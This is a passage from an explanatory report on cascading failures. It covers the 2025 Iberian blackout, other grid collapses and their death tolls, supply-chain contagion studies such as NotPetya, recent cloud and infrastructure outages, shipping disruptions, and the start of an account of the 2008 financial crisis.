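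More spinning generators, whose stored energy slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the European grid. However, Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel's simulations showed larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Spain had some equipment for controlling reactive power but could not use it in time. Only about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had to connect the rest by hand. In France, about half of the shunt reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

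Portugal's wind and solar plants above 1 MW help to control voltage, and none of its generators disconnected before 12:33:18. Its grid collapsed anyway because it was connected to Spain's, as one would expect from the models of coupled networks.

Several engineers quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* consider the investigation sound but incomplete. Miguel de Simón Martín notes that some plant owners told the panel they keep no record of when their generators disconnect. José Luis Domínguez-García says that investigators used simulations where data were missing. The panel could not establish why most plants in the third group disconnected, so the voltage mechanism explains the overall cascade better than it explains each disconnection.

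Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that a separate ENTSO-E investigation had found that overvoltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia, so the Iberian blackout may not be an isolated case of this kind.

### What stopped it at the French border

All generators on one alternating-current grid turn in step. As Spain and Portugal lost generation, their frequency fell and their generators slipped out of step with those in France. When connected grids are out of step, large surges of power flow between them and can disconnect or damage equipment on both sides. Relays on the alternating-current lines across the Pyrenees detected the slip and disconnected the lines at 12:33:21, about two seconds after the slip began.

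The Iberian blackout disturbed France only slightly. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that France lost about 7 MW of demand and that one nuclear power plant disconnected. The rest of continental Europe was barely affected, partly because the link between Spain and France was small compared with the continental grid. ENTSO-E (2025) put Spain's scheduled exports to France at 1,000 MW just before the blackout, and continental operators hold reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW.

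Separation did not help Spain, because its direct-current link to France was set to constant export and kept sending power out for two more seconds while the Iberian grid was short of it. Grid separation limits how far a cascade spreads, but it can leave the part that is cut off in a worse position.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need outside electricity for their pumps, fans and controls, so they cannot start when the whole grid has lost power. To restart the grid, operators can bring in power from a neighbouring grid that is still running, or use a few stations equipped for a black start, which can start alone with batteries or a small diesel generator.

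After a power station black-starts (restarts without power from the grid), it first energises a short stretch of line. Operators then add customers and other power stations in small steps, keeping supply and demand in balance, until they have a working "island". They can join islands once their frequencies and voltages match. An island can collapse if operators energise a long line with hardly any load, which raises the voltage, or add too many customers at once, which lowers the frequency.

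Spain restored power both through lines from neighbouring countries and through black starts. Operators energised a line from France at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and one from Morocco at 13:04. Several hydroelectric stations had begun black starts by about 13:30, and eight electrical islands were running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. Black starts failed in several other regions, which had to wait for power from their neighbours.

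Portugal had a harder start because its only neighbour, Spain, was also blacked out. Its two black-start stations failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. Restoration sped up after 18:36, when the first line from Spain came back. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22, about 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at around 04:00, after nearly 16 hours. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that 99.95% of demand was back by 07:00. Many customers had power much earlier.

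The restart was this quick because France and Morocco still had power and the Iberian equipment was largely intact. The disconnections that spread the blackout had also protected the generators. But telephone systems failed at some local grid companies and power stations, and small solar installations that operators could not control destabilised some islands. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup communications that do not rely on public networks.

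### Four other large failures

The North American blackout of August 2003 developed more slowly. Three high-voltage lines in Ohio touched trees over about half an hour, while operators did not realise how serious the situation was. The failures then spread across eight US states and Ontario in about seven minutes. According to the joint US-Canadian task force that investigated, they stopped because surges weakened with distance, stronger parts of the network absorbed them, and line disconnections isolated areas that had enough generation to support themselves. Quebec, which connects to its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, kept its power.

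India's power grid collapsed twice in two days in July 2012. On the first day, protective equipment on a heavily loaded line between the western and northern grids responded to the high load as if it were a fault and disconnected the line. Northern India lost power. The next afternoon, another failure on the same corridor took down the northern, eastern and north-eastern grids, which covered an area with some 620 million people. The western grid separated and kept running, and the southern grid was safe because only direct-current links joined it to the rest. The usual figure of 620 million overstates how many people lost electricity, because many of them had no supply. In the 2011 census, only about 37% of households in Uttar Pradesh and 16% in Bihar used electricity for lighting.

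The Texas grid came within minutes of total collapse in February 2021, after cold weather had disabled power stations and gas supplies. Its frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes, and at nine minutes generators could have begun disconnecting automatically. Operators stopped the fall by ordering local utilities to cut off customers, and these cuts eventually reached as much as 20,000 MW. Those customers waited days for power because there was still too little generation. A total collapse could have caused a much longer outage. The Wall Street Journal found in 2021 that nine of the 13 generators Texas relied on first to restart the grid after a collapse (a black start) had run into trouble during the storm.

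Nearly all of Chile's national grid went down on 25 February 2025 after a protection system wrongly disconnected a major transmission line. About 19 million people lost power, and most had it back by the next morning. The small, separate grids in the far south stayed on.

The person-days in the table are estimates based on typical waits for power to return. The India figure assumes that power returned at a steady rate, and the Texas figure uses a University of Houston survey in which 69% of residents lost power, for an average of 42 hours. The figures could easily be off by a third. The table includes Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria for comparison, but that outage was mostly not a cascade because the storm destroyed much of the grid directly.

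| Event | Trigger | People affected | Time without power | Person-days | Deaths | What bounded it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North America, 2003 | Lines touching trees | 50 million | Hours to 4 days | About 50 million | About 90 excess deaths in New York City alone | Strong neighbouring networks, line disconnections, direct-current links |
| India, 2012 | Overloaded line | Over 300 million, then 620 million | Up to 13 and 9 hours | Under 200 million | No reliable count | Separation of the western grid, direct-current links to the south |
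| Texas, 2021 | Extreme cold | About 18 million | 42 hours on average | About 30 million | 246 official, about 700 by one excess-death estimate | Deliberate disconnection of customers |
| Chile, 2025 | Faulty line protection | 19 million | Under a day | Under 10 million | At least 3 reported | Edge of the national grid |
| Iberia, 2025 | Rising voltage | 55 million | About 10 hours, up to 16 | About 23 million | 8 official, 167 excess deaths estimated in Spain | Automatic separation from France |
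| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Hurricane | 3.3 million | 84 days on average to the end of 2017 | About 280 million | 2,975 excess deaths estimated | Edge of the island's grid |

These blackouts nearly always stopped at a physical feature of the grid, such as a direct-current link or a weak connection that opened. Texas is the exception, because people decided whom to disconnect. They had time to do so because the shortage developed over hours, while the decisive stage in Spain lasted seconds.

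### What the size statistics can support

The standard test of whether blackout sizes follow a power law comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*. They examined 211 blackouts in the United States between 1984 and 2002, measured by the number of customers affected. A power law fitted only the larger ones, above about 230,000 customers. In that range, the probability of a blackout affecting at least x customers fell roughly as

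x^(−1.3)

In the power law that Clauset and colleagues fitted to blackout sizes, a blackout ten times larger was about twenty times rarer. The exponent is uncertain by about 0.3 either way, partly because only around 59 blackouts were large enough to include in the fit. The largest affected 7.5 million customers, about 33 times as many as the smallest one included. Clauset and colleagues could not rule out other heavy-tailed distributions, including some in which extreme blackouts are much rarer.

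The fit shows how uncertain extrapolation can be, even within one continent. The 2003 blackout, which happened the year after the data end, affected 50 million people. If that corresponds to about 20 million customers, the central estimate implies one blackout of that size roughly every 100 years. The ends of the exponent's uncertainty range imply one about every 30 years or every 400 years, and a single blackout is not enough to determine which is right.

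Extrapolating the power law past the largest grid is a different kind of mistake, because a blackout cannot be larger than the coupled system it spreads through. India joined its regional grids into one synchronised system at the end of 2013, and that system now serves about 1.4 billion people. Even its complete collapse would leave more than four-fifths of humanity unaffected, and the direct loss of power would be confined to one continent or close to it.

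This ceiling can change as grids expand. Continental Europe's synchronised grid added Ukraine and Moldova in 2022 and the Baltic states in February 2025. Old records of blackout sizes cannot show how a newly enlarged grid will fail.

The American data also include both true cascades and storms that broke lines in many places at once. The tail therefore shows how often many customers lose power, but not how often a small initial failure grows into a large one. Using it to estimate an attacker's chances would wrongly treat hurricane damage as evidence of amplification.

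### How many people blackouts kill

Official counts of blackout deaths include the clearest cases, such as people poisoned by carbon monoxide from a generator or people whose ventilator stopped. They miss people whose treatment came too late, so researchers estimate excess mortality, which is the number of deaths above what they would have expected without the blackout.

Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared recorded deaths in 22 regions of Spain and Portugal with the number expected without the blackout. They trained three statistical models on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024, adjusting for temperature, holidays, COVID-19 and long-term trends, and used the one that best predicted deaths in other weeks of early 2025. For the day of the blackout and the two days after it, they estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain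 (95% credible interval 28 to 300), an increase of 2.4%. Women over 84 accounted for 98 of these deaths. In Portugal, they estimated 6 excess deaths, with an interval from 65 fewer deaths to 73 more.

In an earlier study, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's daily mortality monitoring system and estimated a similar total of 147 excess deaths over the same three days. Their estimate was less certain, with an interval from 35 fewer deaths to 330 more, and they had seen comparable rises in other years. They found the largest increase among people aged 65 to 84, whereas Konstantinoudis and Riou found it among people over 84. Death registrations stopped reaching the monitoring system for a few days, but the delay did not affect the final counts.

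Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in deaths, even in Spain. Some of those who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway. Ordinary variation over a longer period can also hide a short rise. The evidence therefore supports a moderate increase in deaths just after the blackout, probably well above Spain's official count of seven, but it does not establish how much the blackout shortened people's lives.

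New York fared worse in its 2003 blackout. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) compared deaths during the blackout with the city's normal pattern, allowing for temperature and season. Accidental deaths more than doubled, and deaths from other causes rose by about 25%. They estimated about 90 excess deaths, most of them from disease, in a city of 8 million. The August heat may explain part of the difference from Spain, where the weather was mild.

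Hurricane Maria knocked out Puerto Rico's entire grid in September 2017, and restoring power to the last customers took about eleven months. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, surveyed 3,299 households and found that they had spent an average of 84 days without electricity by the end of the year. Respondents attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care. Scaling the survey up to the whole island gave an estimate of 4,645 excess deaths, with a wide interval of 793 to 8,498.

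Santos-Burgoa and colleagues (2018) instead used death records and adjusted for the many people who had left the island. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, with an interval of 2,658 to 3,290. This is the better estimate of the total because the survey estimate depends on a few dozen reported deaths. In the poorest municipalities, the risk of death was still higher than normal when the study period ended.

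### Duration and breadth

The Iberian blackout affected about 17 times as many people as Puerto Rico's, but Puerto Rico had about 18 times as many excess deaths as Spain. The average Puerto Rican had by then waited about 200 times as long for power. The estimated excess was about 4 deaths per million residents in Spain and 900 per million in Puerto Rico.

Death rates are much closer when measured per person-day of outage. Mainland Spain had about 19 million person-days of outage, so 167 deaths is about 9 per million person-days, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 16. New York's rate is about 11 if its residents were without power for a day on average. Texas's rate is 8 using the official death count and 23 using the higher estimate, and Puerto Rico's is about 11.

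Some of this agreement is surely luck. Cold killed many of the Texans. In Puerto Rico, the hurricane also destroyed roads, homes and water supplies, so the outage did not cause every excess death there. India would be a good test of the pattern, but about three in ten deaths there went unregistered in 2012.

If the pattern is even roughly right, deaths rise with both the number of people affected and the duration of the blackout. Duration matters more in practice because it can increase far more. A blackout cannot spread beyond its grid, and several have already come close to that limit, but the time without power can range from ten hours to eighty days or more.

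The pattern does not show that the fiftieth day without power is more dangerous than the first, though one might expect it to be once backup fuel runs out. But Puerto Rico received fuel, generators and food from outside, and people could leave. A region without such help might do far worse, so assuming a constant death rate could underestimate deaths in longer or wider outages.

### What can make an outage long

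An outage becomes long mainly when operators have to replace equipment instead of reconnecting it. In Puerto Rico, crews had to put up more than 50,000 poles and thousands of miles of wire with materials that arrived by sea, so no black-start plan could have shortened the work to a day.

Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity at power stations and major substations, are the hardest common item to replace. They can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers usually build each one to order. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that delivery took between five and sixteen months, and sometimes more than twenty. Waiting times have since grown with demand, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average at about 128 weeks in 2025.

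That is the wait for a new transformer, but power can often return sooner. Grids have spare paths, utilities keep and share some spare units, and operators can ration what the remaining equipment carries. In a 2012 trial, the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved a transformer, designed as three smaller units for easier transport, from St. Louis to Houston and had it running in under a week. Losing a few transformers would therefore not normally cause a two-year blackout. The risk grows when a region loses more than it can replace from spares or work around, because it must then wait for a factory to build the rest.

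## Natural experiments on disruption passing between firms

A region waiting for a factory to build its transformers depends on a supply chain, and supply chains also pass failures on. A car plant that stops for lack of one part also stops ordering from its other suppliers, and its dealers soon run out of cars to sell. Economists can trace such losses because many firms publish accounts and some countries have good records of which firms buy from which.

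### Isolating a knock-on loss

A supplier and its customer often do badly in the same year, but that does not show that one harmed the other. A recession would hurt both. To measure what passes between them, economists look for a shock that hits some firms for reasons unrelated to their customers. They then compare those customers with similar firms whose suppliers escaped the shock:

knock-on effect = change among affected customers − change among similar firms

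Suppose the affected customers' profits fall from 6% of assets to 5%, while similar firms' profits rise from 6% to 6.3%. The estimated effect is a loss of 1.3 percentage points, because the affected customers' profits would presumably also have risen to 6.3% without the disruption.

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the shock. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the groups' trends in earlier years. They must also assume that the shock reached the customer firms only through their supplier, which is harder to check. This assumption fails if, for example, a hurricane floods a supplier and also keeps the customer firm's own shoppers at home.

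Even a clean comparison measures only how much the affected firms lose relative to the comparison firms. If a rival in the comparison group sells the cars that an affected car maker could not build, the economy loses less than the affected firm does, and the rival's gain inflates the estimate. If the disruption also hurts the comparison firms, the estimate is too small.

### Disasters, an earthquake and a computer worm

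Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 41 major natural disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013. Listed American firms must name any customer that accounts for more than a tenth of their sales, and the study used these disclosures to find the customers of suppliers headquartered in a disaster area. It excluded pairs of firms within 300 miles of each other, so that one disaster was unlikely to hit both.

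After a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, or about a quarter of the average. Sales did not rebound above normal later, which suggests the customers never made up the lost sales. Customers showed no such drop when a disaster hit a firm they had bought from in the past or would buy from later. That makes it unlikely that the disasters had simply reduced demand in places where both firms sold.

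Customers' sales growth and share prices fell significantly only when the supplier made a specialised input that was hard to replace, as judged by the type of product or the supplier's research spending or patents. The customers' other suppliers also lost 3.8 percentage points of sales growth, probably because a factory that lacks one input needs less of the others.

Across the whole sample, suppliers lost about $246 billion in sales and customers lost $580 billion, an amplification factor of 3.4 (combined losses divided by suppliers' losses). This figure is rough. Adding up sales counts parts twice, since the price of a $100 machine includes the $10 part inside it, but the total also leaves out losses at the customers' other suppliers. Barrot and Sauvagnat also found lower output across whole industries, so rivals did not pick up all the lost business.

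The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in March 2011 allowed a more complete test. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit agency's records on about 750,000 firms, most of them far too small to appear in stock-market data. Nearly 21,000 of these firms had their headquarters in the disaster area. In the following year, sales growth fell by 3.8 percentage points among those firms' customers and 3.1 points among their suppliers. It also fell by 2.8 points among customers' customers and 2.1 points among suppliers' suppliers, with smaller effects on more distant firms. Power shortages may have caused some of these losses, because large electricity users across much of eastern Japan had to cut their consumption by 15% that summer, regardless of who their suppliers were.

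Carvalho and colleagues combined these results with a model of the economy to estimate the national loss. They concluded that the disaster lowered Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points, about 2.2 times the 0.21-point loss there would have been without any supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country.

The factor is much larger if direct damage is defined as the fall in growth in the four worst-hit prefectures. They produced 4.6% of Japan's output, and their growth fell by 2.2 points, which accounts for only about 0.1 points of national growth and gives a factor of nearly 5. Rebuilding may have hidden part of the direct damage, however. The lower factor probably understates the amplification, because it counts losses that firms inside the disaster area passed to one another as direct damage.

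NotPetya is the closest of these cases to a deliberate attack on a supply chain, although most of the firms studied were accidental victims. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released this computer worm through tax software that companies in Ukraine used. It spread through the networks of multinational firms with Ukrainian subsidiaries. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) identified eight listed firms that the worm hit directly, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and followed 233 of those firms' customers. Maersk's customers make a good test group because they had no influence over whether Maersk had an office in Ukraine.

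Affected customers' profits fell by 1.3% of assets compared with similar firms, about a quarter of a typical firm's profit. The eight firms hit directly reported $1.8 billion in costs, and Crosignani and colleagues estimated that customers lost $7.3 billion. The amplification factor, total losses divided by direct losses, is therefore about 5. The version published in 2023 keeps the estimate that customers lost four times as much as the firms hit directly. However, the standard error is nearly half the estimated fall in profits, so a 95% range for the factor runs from about 1.4 to nearly 9.

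The factor of 5 does not include the worm's replication, which is how it reached the eight firms. Those firms' customers lost money because deliveries and services stopped, whether or not the worm had reached the customers too.

| Study | Direct loss | Knock-on loss | Amplification factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barrot and Sauvagnat | $246 billion in sales | $580 billion in sales | 3.4 |
| Carvalho and colleagues | 0.21 points of GDP growth | 0.26 points | 2.2 |
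| Crosignani and colleagues | $1.8 billion in reported costs | $7.3 billion in profits | 5.1 |

Customers of NotPetya's direct victims lost four dollars for every dollar the victims lost, but Crosignani and colleagues found no measurable loss among the customers' customers. Another fourfold increase at that step would have meant losses of about $29 billion. Barrot and Sauvagnat likewise found no significant effect two steps from an American disaster. Both studies could have missed small losses, but losses did not grow anything like fourfold at every step, so the multiples at the first step do not imply a branching ratio λ far above 1. Losses spread further in Japan, where the disaster hit thousands of suppliers at once, many of them severely.

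NotPetya's effects stopped early for several reasons. Customers with at least five suppliers in the failed supplier's industry lost nothing, while those with one to four lost 2.9% of assets. Affected customers spent cash reserves and borrowed from banks, so they did not have to cut jobs or investment. They also formed 13 to 15% more new supplier relationships that year than similar firms did. Maersk handled about 80% of its normal volume by hand while it rebuilt its computers. The attack came during an economic expansion, when banks were willing to lend. In a credit crisis, customers might have cut back sharply, and their own customers would then have felt it.

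### Simulating a whole country's suppliers

Natural experiments can measure only shocks that have happened. To study others, researchers use real records of trade between firms to simulate the loss of a firm or a city.

Inoue and Todo (2020), in *The propagation of economic impacts through supply chains*, simulated a one-month lockdown of Tokyo using records on nearly 1.6 million Japanese firms. Each simulated firm held a stock of inputs and cut production when it ran short or lost orders. The simulated lockdown cost Japan 27 trillion yen, or 5.2% of its annual GDP, and losses elsewhere in Japan were twice those in Tokyo. The amplification factor, total losses divided by losses in Tokyo, is therefore 3 over the whole month.

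The losses grew steadily as stocks ran out. The firms that shut in Tokyo accounted for 21% of national production, but after a month Japan's simulated daily production had fallen by 86%, about four times as much. That seems too high, because the simulated firms could not find new suppliers, whereas real ones would have begun looking within days. Still, NotPetya's victims took months to form some of their new relationships, so the assumption that firms cannot switch suppliers is more realistic for the first weeks than for a long shutdown.

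Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, modelled what would happen if any single company in Hungary failed. They used value-added tax records to reconstruct the trade between about 90,000 firms. They then removed each firm in turn, reduced the output of its customers and suppliers, and passed those reductions on to further customers and suppliers until the losses stopped spreading.

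About 32 companies (0.035%) carried extreme risk, meaning that the failure of any one of them would affect about 23% of national production. By contrast, 99.8% of companies would each affect less than 1%. Size did not explain the differences in risk, since some risky firms were fairly small but supplied something that many others needed.

The 32 firms all had nearly the same effect because they depended on one another, so the failure of any one of them brought down the same core of the economy. This resembles the branching model when λ is greater than 1, where the starting point affects the chance of a large cascade much more than it affects how large the cascade becomes. An attacker who disabled all 32 firms would therefore cause far less than 32 times the damage of disabling one.

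The 23% depends heavily on what Diem and colleagues assumed about substitution. In their model, a factory that loses half of an essential input loses half its output, while other inputs matter only in proportion to their cost. Losing a buckle that makes up 0.1% of the cost of a car would stop the whole plant if the buckle were essential and irreplaceable, but would otherwise cut output by about 0.1%. The assumptions differ by a factor of 1,000 at the first step, and the tax records do not show which one is right for a given purchase. Diem and colleagues had to judge how replaceable each firm's products were from its industry and market share.

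Estimates from real shocks also differ on how easily firms can replace inputs. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019) studied American subsidiaries of Japanese companies after the 2011 earthquake and found that they could barely replace Japanese parts within a few months. Carvalho and colleagues used annual data from the same disaster and found that firms could partly substitute one supplier's inputs for another's. The two results are compatible if substitution mostly takes longer than a few months. A simulation that assumes firms can't substitute inputs may therefore be roughly right about the first weeks of a shock but badly wrong about the rest of the year.

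Using less detailed data introduces an error in the other direction. In 2024, Diem and colleagues compared their firm-level simulation with one that merged all firms in each industry, and the merged version underestimated losses by up to 37%. Merging firms hides cases where one factory has no supplier even though its industry as a whole has plenty.

### Common cause and cascade in recent cases

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Apple and Linux computers were unaffected. The update crashed each computer directly, so this was a common-cause failure. Duncan, Gilbert and colleagues (2024) reported in *CrowdStrike outage disrupts travel and business worldwide after faulty update* that who suffered was partly random, because it depended on which companies in an industry used the product.

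The failure then cascaded as hospitals cancelled appointments and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Although CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, most American airlines took up to two days to recover, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, which is less than half an hour of world output. The estimate does not separate the damage to computers from the losses that followed, so it cannot be used to calculate an amplification factor.

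The cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover at the end of August 2025 directly affected one company, which shut down its systems to contain the intrusion and stopped making cars for about five weeks. Its suppliers still had working computers but had lost their main buyer. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates such events, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. It attributed more than half of the loss to Jaguar Land Rover itself, so the amplification factor (total loss divided by direct loss) was less than 2.

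In the NotPetya study, losses passed to customers, with no significant effect on suppliers, whereas in the Jaguar Land Rover case they passed to suppliers. NotPetya's victims included shipping and drug companies whose suppliers could often sell to somebody else. Many of Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers make parts that fit only its cars. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan so that the company could keep its suppliers in business, which may have stopped the losses from spreading further.

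Cloud computing companies rent out computers and software over the internet, and a fault at one can stop thousands of other businesses. On 20 October 2025, an error at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, made one of its database services unreachable in one region of the United States. Other Amazon services that needed the database failed too. Amazon restored the database in about three hours, but by then the system that starts new virtual servers had a backlog it could not clear. Full recovery took about 15 hours. The failure cascaded within Amazon, but for the businesses that rented the service it more closely resembled a common-cause failure, since they all lost the same supplier at once and most did not bring each other down.

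A similar failure in one building can disrupt services in other countries. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that a power problem at a Google data centre in London in October 2026 disrupted 38 services and interrupted payments across Europe for customers of Revolut, a financial app.

### The American outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, the American air traffic network, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence. The published evidence supports neither a single cause nor a cascade from one to the next, though the timing suggested one or the other.

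The Microsoft outage was itself a cascade. Kiến Thức's *Ba sự cố liên tiếp làm rung chuyển hạ tầng số Mỹ* (2026) summarises the company's preliminary account. A software fault had been present since July in the gateway servers that pass users' requests to Microsoft's online services. About 15 hours before the outage, the company moved Teams chat traffic onto its email service's gateway while about 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service. As servers failed, an automatic system sent their users to the remaining ones. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

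This is the load-sharing mechanism from the mathematical models. The system meant to protect users from one broken server was spreading the overload to the others. With 14% of the capacity missing, each remaining server carried 16% more than normal even before the extra Teams traffic. Once only a fifth of the servers were working, normal traffic would have put five times the usual load on each.

The outage lasted nearly a day and was global, though much of the harm was minor. CityNews reports disruption in 74 countries and territories, and Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports more than 90. Both counts come from Downdetector, which collects users' complaints, so a single complaint can add a country to the count. The Indian airline IndiGo lost email support but kept flying. The British government said that critical services had continued, according to UA.News' *Widespread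 Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026), although a large British trade union described a serious impact on health care.

The air traffic controllers' communications network failed the day after a contractor replaced copper cable with optical fibre and put a new router into service, which flooded the network with data. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country 18 minutes after controllers noticed the problem. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all of them landed safely. As with the deliberate power cuts in Texas, officials accepted a wide disruption to avoid a worse outcome.

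The stop lasted four and a half hours, but its effects continued for days because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. UA.News reports about 12,500 cancellations on 13 November and the FAA's warning that the stop did not cause all of them. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, gives a total of more than 18,000 cancellations. The disruption that followed the stop therefore seems to have caused thousands of cancellations.

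American officials blamed the outages on organisations hurrying to upgrade old systems. AI tools had been finding software flaws faster than organisations could safely fix them. The Financial Times, as summarised by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, reported that officials attributed the Microsoft, air traffic and NSA failures to rushed updates. In an interview reported in *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026), Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, traced the NSA outage to fixes for a flaw that researchers had found with AI the month before.

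The explanation fits the NSA outage best. Microsoft's fault dated from July, and it took two other problems to trigger it. The FAA's contractor was modernising hardware, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in equipment on its own premises. All these organisations were running or changing complicated systems, but they do that every week.

If the outages had a shared cause, it was probably pressure that made separate mistakes more likely. In that case, they were neither a common-cause failure like CrowdStrike's nor a cascade. Microsoft denied any link between its outage and the FAA's. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) quotes T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, who called pure coincidence "statistically improbable". To support that claim, he would need to know how often such failures normally occur, and people report more of them once they start looking. Herbert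 Lin of Stanford University thought a common agent very unlikely but did not rule it out.

In the same article, Marcus Rogers of Purdue University worried that if small errors can do this much damage, a targeted attack might easily do the same. He is right that the outages showed how much depends on a few systems. But the people who made the mistakes already had permission to change those systems, and an attacker would first have to get that access.

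### A blocked sea route

Cloud outages cross borders because customers in many countries use the same provider. A shipping route can spread disruption in a similar way, but more slowly.

From November 2023, Yemen's Houthi movement attacked merchant ships near the southern entrance to the Red Sea, on the route to the Suez Canal, which had been carrying about 15% of the world's seaborne trade. The canal stayed open, but many shipping companies stopped using it. According to the International Monetary Fund, trade through Suez in the first two months of 2024 was half that of a year earlier, while trade around the Cape of Good Hope rose by 74%. The detour added ten days or more to a typical delivery.

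A few factories ran out of parts as a result. Tesla stopped most production at its plant near Berlin for two weeks, and Volvo stopped its plant in Ghent for three days. Disruption had spread from Yemen to Germany and Belgium without physical damage in either country. Yet the volume of world trade in goods grew by nearly 3% in 2024. Most goods arrived late and cost more to ship, but firms could plan around the longer voyages once they became routine.

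The full closure of the Suez Canal from 1967 to 1975 is a natural experiment. War between Israel and Egypt closed the canal, so for most countries the closure had nothing to do with their own economies. James Feyrer compared pairs of countries whose shortest sea route had become much longer with pairs whose route had not changed. Trade and national income fell where the distance had grown. The effect of distance on trade was about half as large as economists usually estimate from ordinary trade data. A long closure therefore damages economies on several continents, but the world economy grew through most of those eight years.

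Most of the oil shipped through the Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, cannot be rerouted. The strait carried about 20 million barrels a day in 2024, roughly a fifth of world oil consumption. Ships cannot sail around it, and the US Energy Information Administration estimated that pipelines avoiding it had about 2.6 million barrels a day of spare capacity. A closure would therefore remove most of that oil from the market until the strait reopened, and raise prices for buyers everywhere. Food trade has the same problem, with much graver consequences.

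### Inventories and substitutes

A stock of parts buys time. If a factory has enough for ten days, a nine-day interruption costs it no production, while a 25-day interruption costs it 15 days. Its customers may have ten days of stock as well, in which case they lose only five days, and the firms that buy from them lose none. If every firm holds enough stock for S days and nobody finds a substitute, a firm n steps away loses

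days of interruption − n × S

provided that the result is above zero. This simple calculation may explain why the damage from NotPetya, which stopped many of its victims for three to four weeks, faded after one step. A 100-day interruption would reach nine steps down the same chain. How far a disruption spreads therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts.

Barrot and Sauvagnat found that losses reached customers about three months later when the supplier that had been hit held large inventories. In response to the 2011 earthquake, Toyota had its suppliers keep several months' worth of computer chips. These stocks let it keep building cars during the global chip shortage after competitors had stopped, but in September 2021 it had to cut its planned production by 40%.

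Services such as air traffic control and cloud computing are more exposed because they can't be stored. Their users need an alternative that works as soon as the service fails, such as a second provider or a way to continue on paper. Keeping one ready costs money every day, even though the outage may never happen.

Over a longer period, substitution can limit disruption more than inventories can. In 2022, Germany faced the loss of Russian gas, which had made up about half its gas imports. Some industry leaders predicted an economic collapse, which is roughly what a model with rigid inputs would produce. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) report in *The power of substitution* that after Russia cut off the gas that summer, Germany bought gas from other countries, reduced its consumption by about 20%, and had only a mild recession. Output fell sharply in the most energy-intensive industries,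 but the losses did not spread through the rest of manufacturing the way rigid models imply. However, Germany had a few months to prepare, money to pay high prices, and a mild winter.

Substitution fails when the input is too specific or when every customer needs the same replacement at once. The customers that escaped NotPetya unharmed had other suppliers to turn to, because the worm had disabled only a few firms in each industry. If an attack exploited a flaw that all the shipping companies shared, having several suppliers would not help. Such a common-cause failure could start a much deeper cascade than these studies found. Their method could not easily measure it, because it needs a comparison group of similar firms whose suppliers still work.

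## Evidence on financial contagion

The financial crisis of 2008 is the clearest documented cascade with global reach. It began with losses on American "subprime" mortgages, which were loans to borrowers with poor credit, and on securities built from them. By early 2009, output was falling on several continents. In *The Crisis*, Blanchard (2009) put the initial losses at about $250 billion and the expected loss of world output from 2008 to 2015 at about $4.7 trillion, nearly 20 times as much. Stock markets lost about $26 trillion in value, but much of that was a fall in what investors would pay for shares, and prices later recovered.

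### From mortgages to world trade

American house prices began to fall in 2006, and many subprime borrowers stopped paying. Banks had packaged the loans into securities and sold them around the world, so it was unclear who held the losses. In August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could not value their mortgage securities, and banks grew reluctant to lend to one another. A month later, depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a British lender that held very little American subprime debt but depended on short-term borrowing from other institutions.

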